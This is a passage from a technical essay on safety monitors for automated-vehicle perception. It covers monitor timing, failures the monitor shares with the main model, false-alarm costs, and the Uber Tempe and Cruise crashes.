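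If a box touches something, the boxes may be too coarse, so the monitor halves the time step and computes a finer chain. It repeats this for as long as its 25 ms budget allows. Each round takes about twice as long as the last, so the monitor can estimate whether another will fit. If a box still touches something after the last round, a simpler controller takes over until the learned one has proposed safe commands for 1.25 s.

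The team chose the one-second look-ahead because the car could stop within about that time at up to 1.5 m/s. The full-sized car in the example needs 2.5 s to stop from 20 m/s, so it would have to look more than 2.5 s ahead to allow for the delays. In simulation, the small car collided in 93 of 1,440 runs, mostly at its top speed. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) extends the tests to moving opponents and reports that a much longer look-ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the simpler controller then drove far more of the time.

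The real car had no collisions in 80 runs on a track without obstacles. Its monitor ran on a Jetson TX2, an older embedded computer.

| Time budget | Average run time | Longest run time, averaged over five runs | Missed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 4.7–5.6 ms | 10.9–24.5 ms | 0.5–1.7% |
| 25 ms | 8.9–10.9 ms | 24.4–31.6 ms | 0–0.07% |

Most overruns still finished within the 50 ms control period, but in one configuration the longest run time averaged 31.6 ms with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms, so at least one check probably took more than 50 ms. The averages may also be too favourable, because the check ends early when it keeps finding danger, which happened often on the narrow track. In simulation on a much faster laptop, the check missed 2.6–2.8% of its 25 ms budgets. Musau and colleagues report the longest times they observed because they couldn't derive a worst case for software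 this complex, so the figures don't guarantee an upper limit.

### Waiting for the alarm to persist

Many false alarms last only a frame or two, so designers often require an alarm to persist before the car reacts. The earlier monitor, which flags 1% of safe frames at ten frames a second, raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. If its errors are independent, the car reacts to a false alarm about every 17 minutes when the rule requires two flags in a row, and about every 28 hours when it requires three.

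Each extra frame takes 100 ms, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m, so the three-frame rule uses 4 m of the 15 m margin. The delay can be longer if the monitor sometimes loses the pedestrian. A monitor that detects them in 90% of frames, independently, has only a 73% chance of detecting them in all of the first three. The one-second suppression in Uber's test car would use more than the whole margin. The benefit is also smaller than calculated, because real errors are rarely independent. A reflection that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

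*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its monitor reads the internal activations of a lidar detector and estimates whether the detector has missed an object. It can judge a single frame or a sequence of frames half a second apart. Going from one frame to eight, at the same alarm threshold, cut false alarms from 46% to 23% of the frames without a miss. But the share of frames with a miss that the monitor caught also fell, from 71% to 48%. Strong evidence in the newest frame can still trigger an alarm, so this isn't a strict persistence rule, but using more frames made the monitor slower to raise an alarm.

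### How fast recent monitors are

Published run times are hard to compare because papers start and stop timing at different points. The table includes two systems that don't check perception, to show how long a full warning chain (TriDrive) and a set of simple rules (*SENTIL*, 2026) take to run. *SENTIL* tested 60 logical rules about a real automated vehicle's behaviour during a two-hour drive.

| Monitor | Hardware | Run time | What the time covers |
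|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues | RTX 5090 GPU and a CPU | Under 1.2 ms | Summarising the activations and judging them |
| *SENTIL* | Raspberry Pi 4 | Mean 9.57 ms, 99th percentile 10.71 ms | Testing all 60 rules |
| *TriDrive* | Comma four device and RX 9060 GPU | Median 83–138 ms, 99th percentile 218–280 ms | Camera frame to warning score |
| *PRISA* | Jetson AGX Thor | 194 ms | Perception to risk assessment |

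SENTIL missed no deadlines in 612,000 cycles on a very cheap computer, which is strong evidence that rule checks can be fast and steady. The time for Yatbaz's monitor excludes the lidar detector, whose early layers must run first, and data transfer between processors. Even so, false alarms are clearly a bigger problem for it than speed. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, its best version also had to flag 76% of the frames without one.

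More capable monitors may be much slower. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a gate that rejects images in which a detector has probably missed a person. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all test images, and 84.5% of those in the images the gate accepted. But the gate needs a second large network, and the paper gives no run time. It suggests checking only every few frames to save computation. At ten frames a second, checking every fifth frame could delay the check on a missed pedestrian by up to 400 ms, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 8 m.

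### Making a gate faster

A gate adds less delay if the planner starts work on the unchecked world model while the gate examines it. Only the release of the finished plan then has to wait for the check, so the total time is the longer of t_check and t_resp rather than their sum. If planning takes 60 ms, a 50 ms check adds no delay, provided that the two don't slow each other down on a shared processor.

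Designers can also pipeline the work, so perception starts on the next frame while the gate checks the last one. This keeps outputs coming at the normal rate, but each is still 50 ms older than it would be without the gate. *Beyond Planning* (2026) suggests that a fast controller can compensate for much of this delay. In its simulations, perception ran only five times a second with a 100 ms delay. Driving performance collapsed when the car held each command until the next perception result, but stayed close to normal when a fast control path, which took less than 0.5 ms, kept updating the commands in between. Such a path can keep the car steady in its lane, but it can't react to a pedestrian who is missing from the last perception result.

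Gating only high-risk outputs saves more time, if the car can recognise them. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), a monitor for unfamiliar objects, calls its large model only when the detector reports an object, which let it skip the call in 37–76% of frames. A gate with the same trigger would skip the example frame, because the detector found nothing in it. A trigger based on speed or a map avoids this problem. Weng and Yun switched their network to its slower, high-resolution mode only near traffic lights. In one setting, this reduced red-light violations to 15, from 42 with low resolution throughout. A gate could likewise run its slow check only near crossings, though it would still have to meet the deadline there.

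### What to measure

The deciding measurement for a given car is the time from a hazard becoming visible to the brakes engaging. Engineers should measure it under the computer's full normal load, with the main model made to miss the hazard, and compare the slowest responses with the time available before braking would be too late. They should also measure the delay each design adds when perception is correct. If the slowest responses with inline gating are fast enough and the steering stays stable, parallel interruption has little timing advantage. If they are too slow, the car needs a faster check, a lower speed or a different design.

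Sinha and colleagues show how to measure such a delay end to end. Their device lights an LED in front of a camera and uses a light sensor on the display to detect when the LED's image appears, timing both events with the same clock. On a car, a brake-pressure sensor could replace the light sensor. In their standard setup with direct transfer to the GPU, the whole path took 16.2 ms on average, but the software accounted for only 0.96 ms. Timing only the monitor's code could therefore miss most of the delay.

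The test also has to run long enough to catch rare stalls. The 98 ms outlier appeared in a series of 50,000 runs, equivalent to 83 minutes of driving at ten frames a second.

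## Do the monitor and the model fail together?

A monitor that misses the same pedestrian as the perception model does not help, even if it meets every deadline. All three patterns depend on their parts failing on different inputs. Voting depends on this most, because any two channels that fail together outvote the third.

### What a few shared errors cost

If each of three channels misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, the formula for independent errors gives a two-of-three vote about 3 misses per million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's errors are common-cause failures that hit all three channels at once, for instance in thick fog, and that the rest stay independent. With a channel error rate of e, the vote then misses a pedestrian with probability

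$$P \approx \beta e + 3\big((1-\beta)e\big)^2$$

For e = 10⁻³ and β = 10%, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

| Share of errors common to all channels | Misses per million, two-of-three vote | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 334 times |
| 1% | 13 | 77 times |
| 10% | 102 | 10 times |
| 50% | 501 | 2 times |

At 10%, shared errors account for nearly all the misses. Eliminating every independent error in all three channels would only reduce misses from 102 to 100 per million.

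The same problem affects a gate or a parallel monitor. Suppose the monitor, like the model, misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but misses one in ten of those that the model misses. Both then miss 100 pedestrians per million, compared with one per million if their misses were independent. An excellent overall miss rate can therefore be a poor measure of how much protection a monitor adds.

### Programs that separate teams wrote

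Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities separately write programs from the same specification. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

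Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from California also failed on all 71. A vote among those three would have been no better than the Virginia program alone.

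The students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame neither mistake on the specification.

The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it.

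The experiment also shows a large benefit from diversity, although people often cite it as a case against diversity. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that the average two-of-three vote among these programs was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. By the published counts, the average program failed on 702 inputs per million, and the average vote would have failed on about 37, if we count every case in which two of its three programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. The vote thus reduced failures by a factor of 19, roughly what a shared fraction of 5% would produce, instead of the factor of more than 600 expected from independent failures.

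### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explain why separate teams aren't enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed program fails on input x. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

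$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the programs fail together more often than independent programs would, even if the teams never communicate and their programs share no bug.

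For example, suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see because they wear dark clothes at night, and any newly built camera detector misses 10% of these and none of the others. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Two such detectors both miss 1% of the hard pedestrians, or 100 per million pedestrians. If their misses were independent across all pedestrians, both would miss only one per million. A two-of-three vote among such detectors misses 280 per million.

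The way out is to make different inputs hard for different channels. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose a camera detector misses 10% of pedestrians in the dark, a lidar detector misses 10% of those in fog, and each condition affects 1% of pedestrians. If darkness and fog coincide only by chance, both detectors miss one pedestrian per million. If half of the pedestrians in fog are also in the dark, both miss 50 per million. If the two conditions never coincide, the detectors never miss the same pedestrian, which is better than if they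 failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but see no way to justify assuming it for a real system.

Deliberate diversity can make a majority vote worse. Suppose camera and radar fail together in 0.5% of situations, radar and lidar in another 0.5%, and camera and lidar in a further 0.5%. Each channel fails in 1% of situations, but the vote fails in 1.5%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods for a two-of-three system.

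### How often neural networks share errors

The detector study by Nagao and Machida directly measures overlap. For each image, they divided the number of objects that every detector got wrong by the number of all real and ghost objects, then averaged over the images. No voting rule can recover an object that every detector got wrong, so this overlap limits what any vote can achieve.

In the most diverse group of three, all three were wrong on about 5% of objects. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on at most 0.3%. Gao's traffic-sign classifiers showed a similar pattern. Their majority vote failed about seven times as often as it would have if their errors had been independent.

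Neither study isolates what causes the overlap. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, did so with small networks that recognise handwritten letters. They trained pairs of networks and varied the architecture, the method for setting the initial weights and the training data. They then measured the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks always fail on the same images. For two networks with the same error rate p, both are wrong with probability

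$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The last column of the table follows from this formula and the networks' average accuracy.

| What differed between the two networks | Error correlation | If one is wrong, chance that the other is too |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 74% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 74% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 62% |
| All three | 0.58 | 62% |

If errors were independent, the last column would show about 10%. Changing the architecture made no difference, which suggests that running two well-known detectors trained on the same public dataset would add little diversity. Separate training data helped only a little, lowering the correlation from 0.73 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. If a correlation of 0.58 held for channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, adding a second channel would reduce the misses only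 from 1,000 to about 580 per million pedestrians.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. The networks' errors were almost perfectly correlated on the images where both were most confident, but the correlation fell to between about 0.25 and 0.45 on the least certain eighth. The confident groups presumably contain few errors, so those correlations rest on little data. But neither a confidence score nor a comparison between the networks would reveal a confident error that both make.

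The team also trained networks to fail on different images. This could reduce the average correlation between their failures to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. The networks were tiny, the images were simple, and the error rates were about 10% or more, so the exact correlations probably wouldn't be the same in a car.

Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model can also make correlated errors, even if each has its own training data, according to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). Two suppliers who start from the same pretrained vision network could therefore deliver channels that are less independent than they appear.

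In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), errors were less correlated on average between language models from different families than between models from the same family. Among models of similar size, however, the correlations for the two groups overlapped substantially.

The same study tested whether detectors trained on two models' internal signals could find claims on which the models agreed but were both wrong. The detectors scored 0.83 on a dataset of film reviews, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 to 0.68 on three other datasets. A monitor that uses a perception network's activations might likewise catch some shared errors that a vote can't, but this has not been shown for pedestrian detection.

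### A better model can leave the monitor with harder errors

The overlap can also change when engineers retrain the main model. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, paired a learned driving controller with a monitor that could trigger emergency braking. They saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version without the monitor in the same 2,400 simulated city scenarios. They then replayed the runs with the monitor to measure its coverage, the share of crashes it prevented.

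| | Controller at stage 2 | Controller at stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor, lightest traffic | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Monitor coverage, lightest traffic | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, lightest traffic | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, average of four traffic levels | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The later controller was much safer than the earlier one on its own, but slightly more dangerous with the monitor. The effect was largest when the team doubled the number of other vehicles. Without the monitor, the later controller crashed 26% less often than the earlier one, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often.

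The likely explanation is that the controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes the monitor used to prevent, and the remaining ones were harder for both. The controller trained without the monitor, so it was not exploiting the monitor's gaps, as a planner trained against its own gate might.

An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate. This undermines a common safety argument, in which engineers test the monitor once and multiply its miss rate by the failure rate of each new model.

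Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their controller was immature and crashed every few kilometres, and the five versions came from a single training run. Coverage didn't fall steadily: in the lightest traffic, it rose from 69% at stage 3 to 72% at stage 4. The monitor also reduced crashes at every stage, although the experiment gave it no way to cause any, for example by braking hard in front of another car.

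### Would a different kind of monitor share fewer errors?

Defenders of redundancy can reply that most of these programs and networks were too similar. A monitor with different sensors, separate training data or a check that doesn't use machine learning should share fewer errors with the model.

The case for using different kinds of sensors is strong in principle. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for separate sensing subsystems instead of one channel that fuses all the sensor data. Mud on a camera lens doesn't affect radar, and metal plates on the road can cause errors in radar without affecting a camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also states that redundancy works reasonably well for isolated conditions, such as when direct sunlight blinds a camera but radar still measures distances.

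But the same paper identifies causes of failure that can affect several sensors at once. Software can freeze or delay frames before the car combines them. A calibration error can shift one sensor's objects relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Fog can affect both camera and lidar. If the specification never mentions people lying on the road, every team may build a channel that ignores them, whatever sensor it uses.

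Gottschalk and colleagues tested a toy version of different sensors by showing networks up to five views of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more efficiently than their other methods, but the errors were still far from independent. The views were all projections of the same data, so physically different sensors might do better. Designers need to know how often real camera, lidar and radar channels miss the same pedestrian, but none of these works measures that.

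The evidence for separate training data is weaker. It consists mainly of the drop from 0.71 to 0.58 in Gottschalk's experiment, and that drop came with slightly lower accuracy.

The best evidence on non-learned checks comes from the lidar detector in Perception Simplex, for which Bansal's team found no confirmed misses in clear weather. A detector that misses almost nothing will rarely fail together with the main model, no matter how the main model fails. The result doesn't extend to fog or smoke, where the main model is also likely to perform poorly.

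*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) goes further and removes the monitor's own perception. The main system has to submit evidence that its next action is safe, such as lidar readings that show unobstructed lines across the path ahead. Each sensor signs its readings so that the main system can't fake them, and a small program checks whether they are sufficient. If a pedestrian blocks the beams, the main system can't produce the evidence, even if its network missed the pedestrian. The design still relies on the lidar, so a lidar fault can mislead both the main system and the check.

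The monitor in Terrosi's experiment already had its own lidar and used no machine learning, and its coverage still fell. That is a problem for the reply, but the lidar may not have missed more obstacles, because Terrosi and colleagues count a crash as uncovered both when the monitor fails to detect the obstacle and when it brakes but the car still crashes. If another car cuts in at close range, for instance, a monitor that can only brake may not prevent a crash, however well it detects obstacles.

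Separate sensing therefore seems the best way to reduce overlap between the monitor's failures and the model's, particularly with a simple geometric check, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about functional diversity, in which subsystems use different physical principles. Such diversity helps against physical sensor failures, but design errors in the processing may still be correlated.

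### Measuring the overlap on the road

The most useful figure from field data is the share of the model's dangerous misses that the monitor also missed. To calculate it, engineers need the channels' separate outputs, recorded before the car combines them, and a reference that shows what was really there.

Disagreements between the channels can't replace that reference, because a pedestrian whom both channels miss produces no disagreement. Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians, each channel logs 900 of them, and 860 appear in both logs. Together the logs contain 940 different pedestrians, and both channels missed the other 60. An engineer who assumed that the channels miss pedestrians independently would estimate the total at 900 × 900 / 860, or about 942, and conclude that both channels had missed only two.

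Human labellers can provide a reference by checking a random sample of recordings, including stretches where the channels agreed. They can also use later frames, since someone barely visible at 40 m may be obvious at 10 m. Collisions, near misses and interventions by safety drivers add further cases, but only after something has gone wrong.

*Differences in Detection* (2026) describes a method that matches the outputs of two detectors to the labelled objects, separates the misses they share from those made by only one, and sorts them by type of error. For a safety monitor, engineers should count each pedestrian once instead of once per frame, because consecutive frames are nearly the same. They should also break the results down by light, weather, distance and type of road user, since a low average rate of shared misses can hide a condition in which both channels usually fail.

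A few hundred of the model's misses can be enough to detect a large overlap with the monitor's. If the monitor missed 30 of 300 pedestrians that the model had missed, the true share that both miss is probably between 7% and 14% of the model's misses. If the model misses one pedestrian in 1,000, collecting those 300 cases takes about 300,000 labelled pedestrians, which is a lot of work but feasible for a large fleet.

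Near-independence is much harder to prove. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 3 pedestrians per million, engineers would need about a million encounters without a miss. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a sufficiently low correlation between two channels takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that independently written programs fail independently at extremely high levels of reliability.

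Any measured overlap also applies only to the versions tested. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the learned component requires a new assessment of the model and monitor together. A company could do part of this cheaply by running each new model and the existing monitor on a library of recorded hazards. But the library has to keep growing, because a model that has learned to handle the old hazards will fail mostly on new ones.

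## What a false alarm costs and what follows an alarm

A monitor whose errors differ from the model's will disagree with it more often, and some of these disagreements will be false alarms because the model is right. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, delaying its response or removing its ability to brake. Each of these changes also makes the car more likely to hit a pedestrian the model has missed.

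### How often a good monitor stops the car

Suppose a monitor runs ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 safe checks, which would be excellent by the standards of the research so far. An hour of driving contains 36,000 checks, so the monitor would raise 36,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.36 false alarms an hour. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would have 3,600 false alarms a day.

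With three such monitors, the result depends on the rule that combines them.

| Rule for braking | False alarms per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.36 | 2.8 hours |
| Any of three | 1.08 | 56 minutes |
| Two of three, independent | 0.00001 | 93,000 hours |
| Two of three, with 1% of false alarms common to all three | 0.0036 | 280 hours |

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, gave the same factor of three for braking on any one sensor's request, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*. Two-of-three voting almost eliminates false alarms if they are independent, but they become over 300 times as frequent if 1% of them are shared.

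After a single bad check, a gate can resend the last accepted trajectory for one cycle, which passengers wouldn't notice. A parallel monitor that brakes on its first alarm jolts them, while a voter ignores an alarm that only one channel raises.

Dangerous errors are rare, so even a good monitor's alarms are mostly false. If the perception model makes one dangerous miss in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches it, the monitor raises one real alarm and 360 false ones in that time.

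### Why the frames don't simply add up

The figure of 0.36 an hour counts every flagged frame as a separate alarm, although a single reflection can make the monitor wrongly flag many frames in a row. If each false alarm lasts two seconds, or 20 frames, 0.36 flagged frames an hour amount to one false alarm every 56 hours.

The simple sum therefore overstates the number of needless stops. But a three-frame persistence rule would not prevent any of them, because each episode lasts 20 frames.

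False alarms also cluster by place. When NHTSA investigated needless braking in Freightliner trucks, its test centre drove one over a steel trench plate of the kind used at roadworks. If a plate like that triggers the monitor, every truck on the route may brake there every day, even if the fleet's average false-alarm rate is low. Engineers should therefore also count false alarms by location.

### What needless braking does on the road

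The harm depends largely on how long the car brakes and who is behind it. Suppose the example car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s for no reason, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes equally hard. If the car brakes to a standstill, the driver behind needs a gap of 30 m to avoid hitting it. With a gap of 20 m, they would hit the car at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the monitor releases the brakes after half a second, the gap shrinks by only about 6 m.

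Automatic emergency braking in production cars works much like a parallel monitor, except that a human is usually driving. NHTSA's investigations of unwanted braking include *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) on the Nissan Rogue, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) on the Honda CR-V and Accord, another investigation of the same name on two other Hondas, and *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) on Teslas.

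| Vehicles | Reports | Reported crashes | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–18 | 843 | 14 | Nissan offered new radar software |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47, from all sources | Honda offered new software in July 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis |
| Daimler trucks, 2017–22 | 347 | 24 | NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis |
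| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 25,900 | 0 | NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 |

These counts can't be turned into rates because many owners never report needless braking, and NHTSA noticed that complaints about Teslas rose with news coverage. The crashes are also alleged, and NHTSA may not have confirmed them.

The Tesla case concerns cruise control and the Autopilot and FSD driver-assistance systems, not emergency braking. Drivers typically reported losing 10–20 mph over one to three seconds on fast roads, often in sunshine with shadows on the pavement. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not concluded that there was no defect.

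Tesla released two software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. The agency's summary doesn't cover whether the updated cars react later to real obstacles, so it isn't clear whether Tesla improved detection or only made it less sensitive.

The trucks could brake much harder. In some of the Freightliner reports, the brakes brought the truck to a complete stop in its lane. According to NHTSA, the wider investigation of Daimler trucks includes 13 reports of injury and one of a death. The contrast with Tesla fits the calculation above, although truck operators and car owners may report very different kinds of incident.

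Honda's case shows how hard it is to agree on what a defect is. NHTSA recorded 93 injury incidents that may be related, while Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. Honda won in court after arguing that an imperfect system isn't necessarily legally defective, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. In a statement published by the Miami Herald (2026) in April, Honda said the allegations did not reflect how the system commonly performs in the real world.

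Three months later, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) for dealers said that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. A revised bulletin a week later dropped that explanation and said the software enhanced the driver's experience by changing when or how strongly the car slows.

Reported incidents for all of these systems were far less frequent than the hypothetical monitor's false alarms. The Tesla total is about one report for every 27 cars over several years. A monitor with 0.36 separate false alarms an hour would make a car driven 300 hours a year brake needlessly 108 times a year. A driverless car also has nobody to override the braking by pressing the accelerator.

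### One second in Tempe

Uber's engineers tried to avoid this kind of braking in their test cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how in its report on the 2018 crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator got no alert when this second began. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked hard. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because the designers did not let it brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

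| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 s | The software placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It predicted a collision and began suppressing braking |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ended, and the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
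| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB's speed data allow a rough estimate of the effect of the one-second suppression. The car was about 22 m away when suppression began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, and the extra time might have let the pedestrian get clear. But the system also limited how fast braking could increase, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 56 km/h even without the suppression. Removing the one-second wait alone would have helped little. Uber later removed the wait and also raised the limit to 20 m/s³.

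No independent parallel monitor was active during the crash, so it is not an example of one reacting too late. The suppressed braking was the driving system's own. The car had a separate monitor, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the computer drove. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for prioritising commands if both systems ordered braking.

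Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it slowed to below 10 mph before impact. The system would have started braking 1.4 s before the original impact, only 0.2 s before Uber's software detected the emergency. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a good result, but in Thatcham Research's track test with a dummy, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

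The Tempe crash is therefore evidence for keeping an independent interrupt active and against delaying an alarm that is already late. We can't tell how many needless stops the suppression prevented, because the NTSB gives no false-alarm rate. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

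### Who or what takes over

In Tempe, the main fallback was the operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB considers such distraction a typical effect of automation, because people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. A human fallback therefore tends to become less reliable as the driving system improves. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. Alerts can help a distracted driver, but only if the monitor detects the problem. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD does so in poor visibility.

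A remote operator can't prevent a collision half a second away. If the operator needs five seconds to open the camera feed and understand the scene, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time. Operators are more useful once the car has stopped and someone has to decide whether it may move again. False alarms then take up staff time. If each of the example fleet's 3,600 daily alarms takes two minutes to review, the reviews take 120 hours of work a day.

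A stored stop needs no human and no new planning because the car follows a braking trajectory that it checked before the alarm. This makes it the best fallback when the planner has crashed or perception has failed. But its safety depends on how accurate the world model was when the car checked the trajectory. The designer also has to choose how hard to brake. Hard braking can surprise the driver behind. Braking at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s gives that driver more time to react, but the stop takes 10 s and 100 m, and someone could step into a path that was clear when the car checked it.

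A simple planner can respond to such changes and may be able to reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in a live lane. To do that safely, it needs at least a basic obstacle detector of its own, because an error in the main world model may have caused the alarm.

The most capable fallback is a second full channel, which can finish the journey or drive to a safe place. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since passengers may not notice the switch. However, the second channel has to be running and up to date before the alarm, which roughly doubles the sensing and computing. It may also share the first channel's blind spots. Once the second channel takes over, the car has lost its backup, so it still needs a stored stop in case that channel fails too.

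### A safe manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

A minimal risk manoeuvre can itself be dangerous if the car has misread the situation. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

Cruise's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at speeds up to about 7 mph (11 km/h). The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera captured her legs, but the software did not track them as part of a pedestrian.

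Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a stationary car blocks traffic and others may run into it. But doing so safely required knowing that the car had hit a person and where that person was. Without that information, staying still was much safer. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

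The Zoox robotaxi that moved off beside a fallen scooter rider in 2025 raised the same problem. Designers can treat any contact with a person, or the sudden disappearance of someone close to the car, as a reason to hold the brakes until a remote operator has checked all around the car. Some false alarms will then leave a car blocking a lane for several minutes. That delay is reasonable on a city street, but a car stopped on a railway crossing may have to move before anyone can check.

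### Choosing a threshold

Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on how likely it is to be real and on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, s the chance that the response prevents the harm, C_M the harm from ignoring a real alarm, and C_F the harm from responding needlessly. Responding is worthwhile if

$$q\,s\,C_M > (1-q)\,C_F$$

In the earlier example, there were 360 false alarms for each real one. If emergency braking always prevents the collision, braking on every alarm makes sense only if a needless emergency stop does less than 1/360 of the harm of hitting the pedestrian. If braking works half the time, the limit falls to 1/720. A designer who estimates that a needless stop does 1/100 of the harm of a collision therefore has to reduce the false alarms or choose a milder response. Briefly easing off would be below the 1/720 limit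 if it did 1/1,000 of the harm of a collision and still prevented the collision half the time.

That calculation uses the average alarm. To set the threshold, the designer should apply it to the weakest alarms that would still trigger the response, since these are the most likely to be false.

The car can also match its response to the object. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, emergency braking stops the car for a pedestrian but slows it only slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor can't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything it detects would seriously reduce availability.

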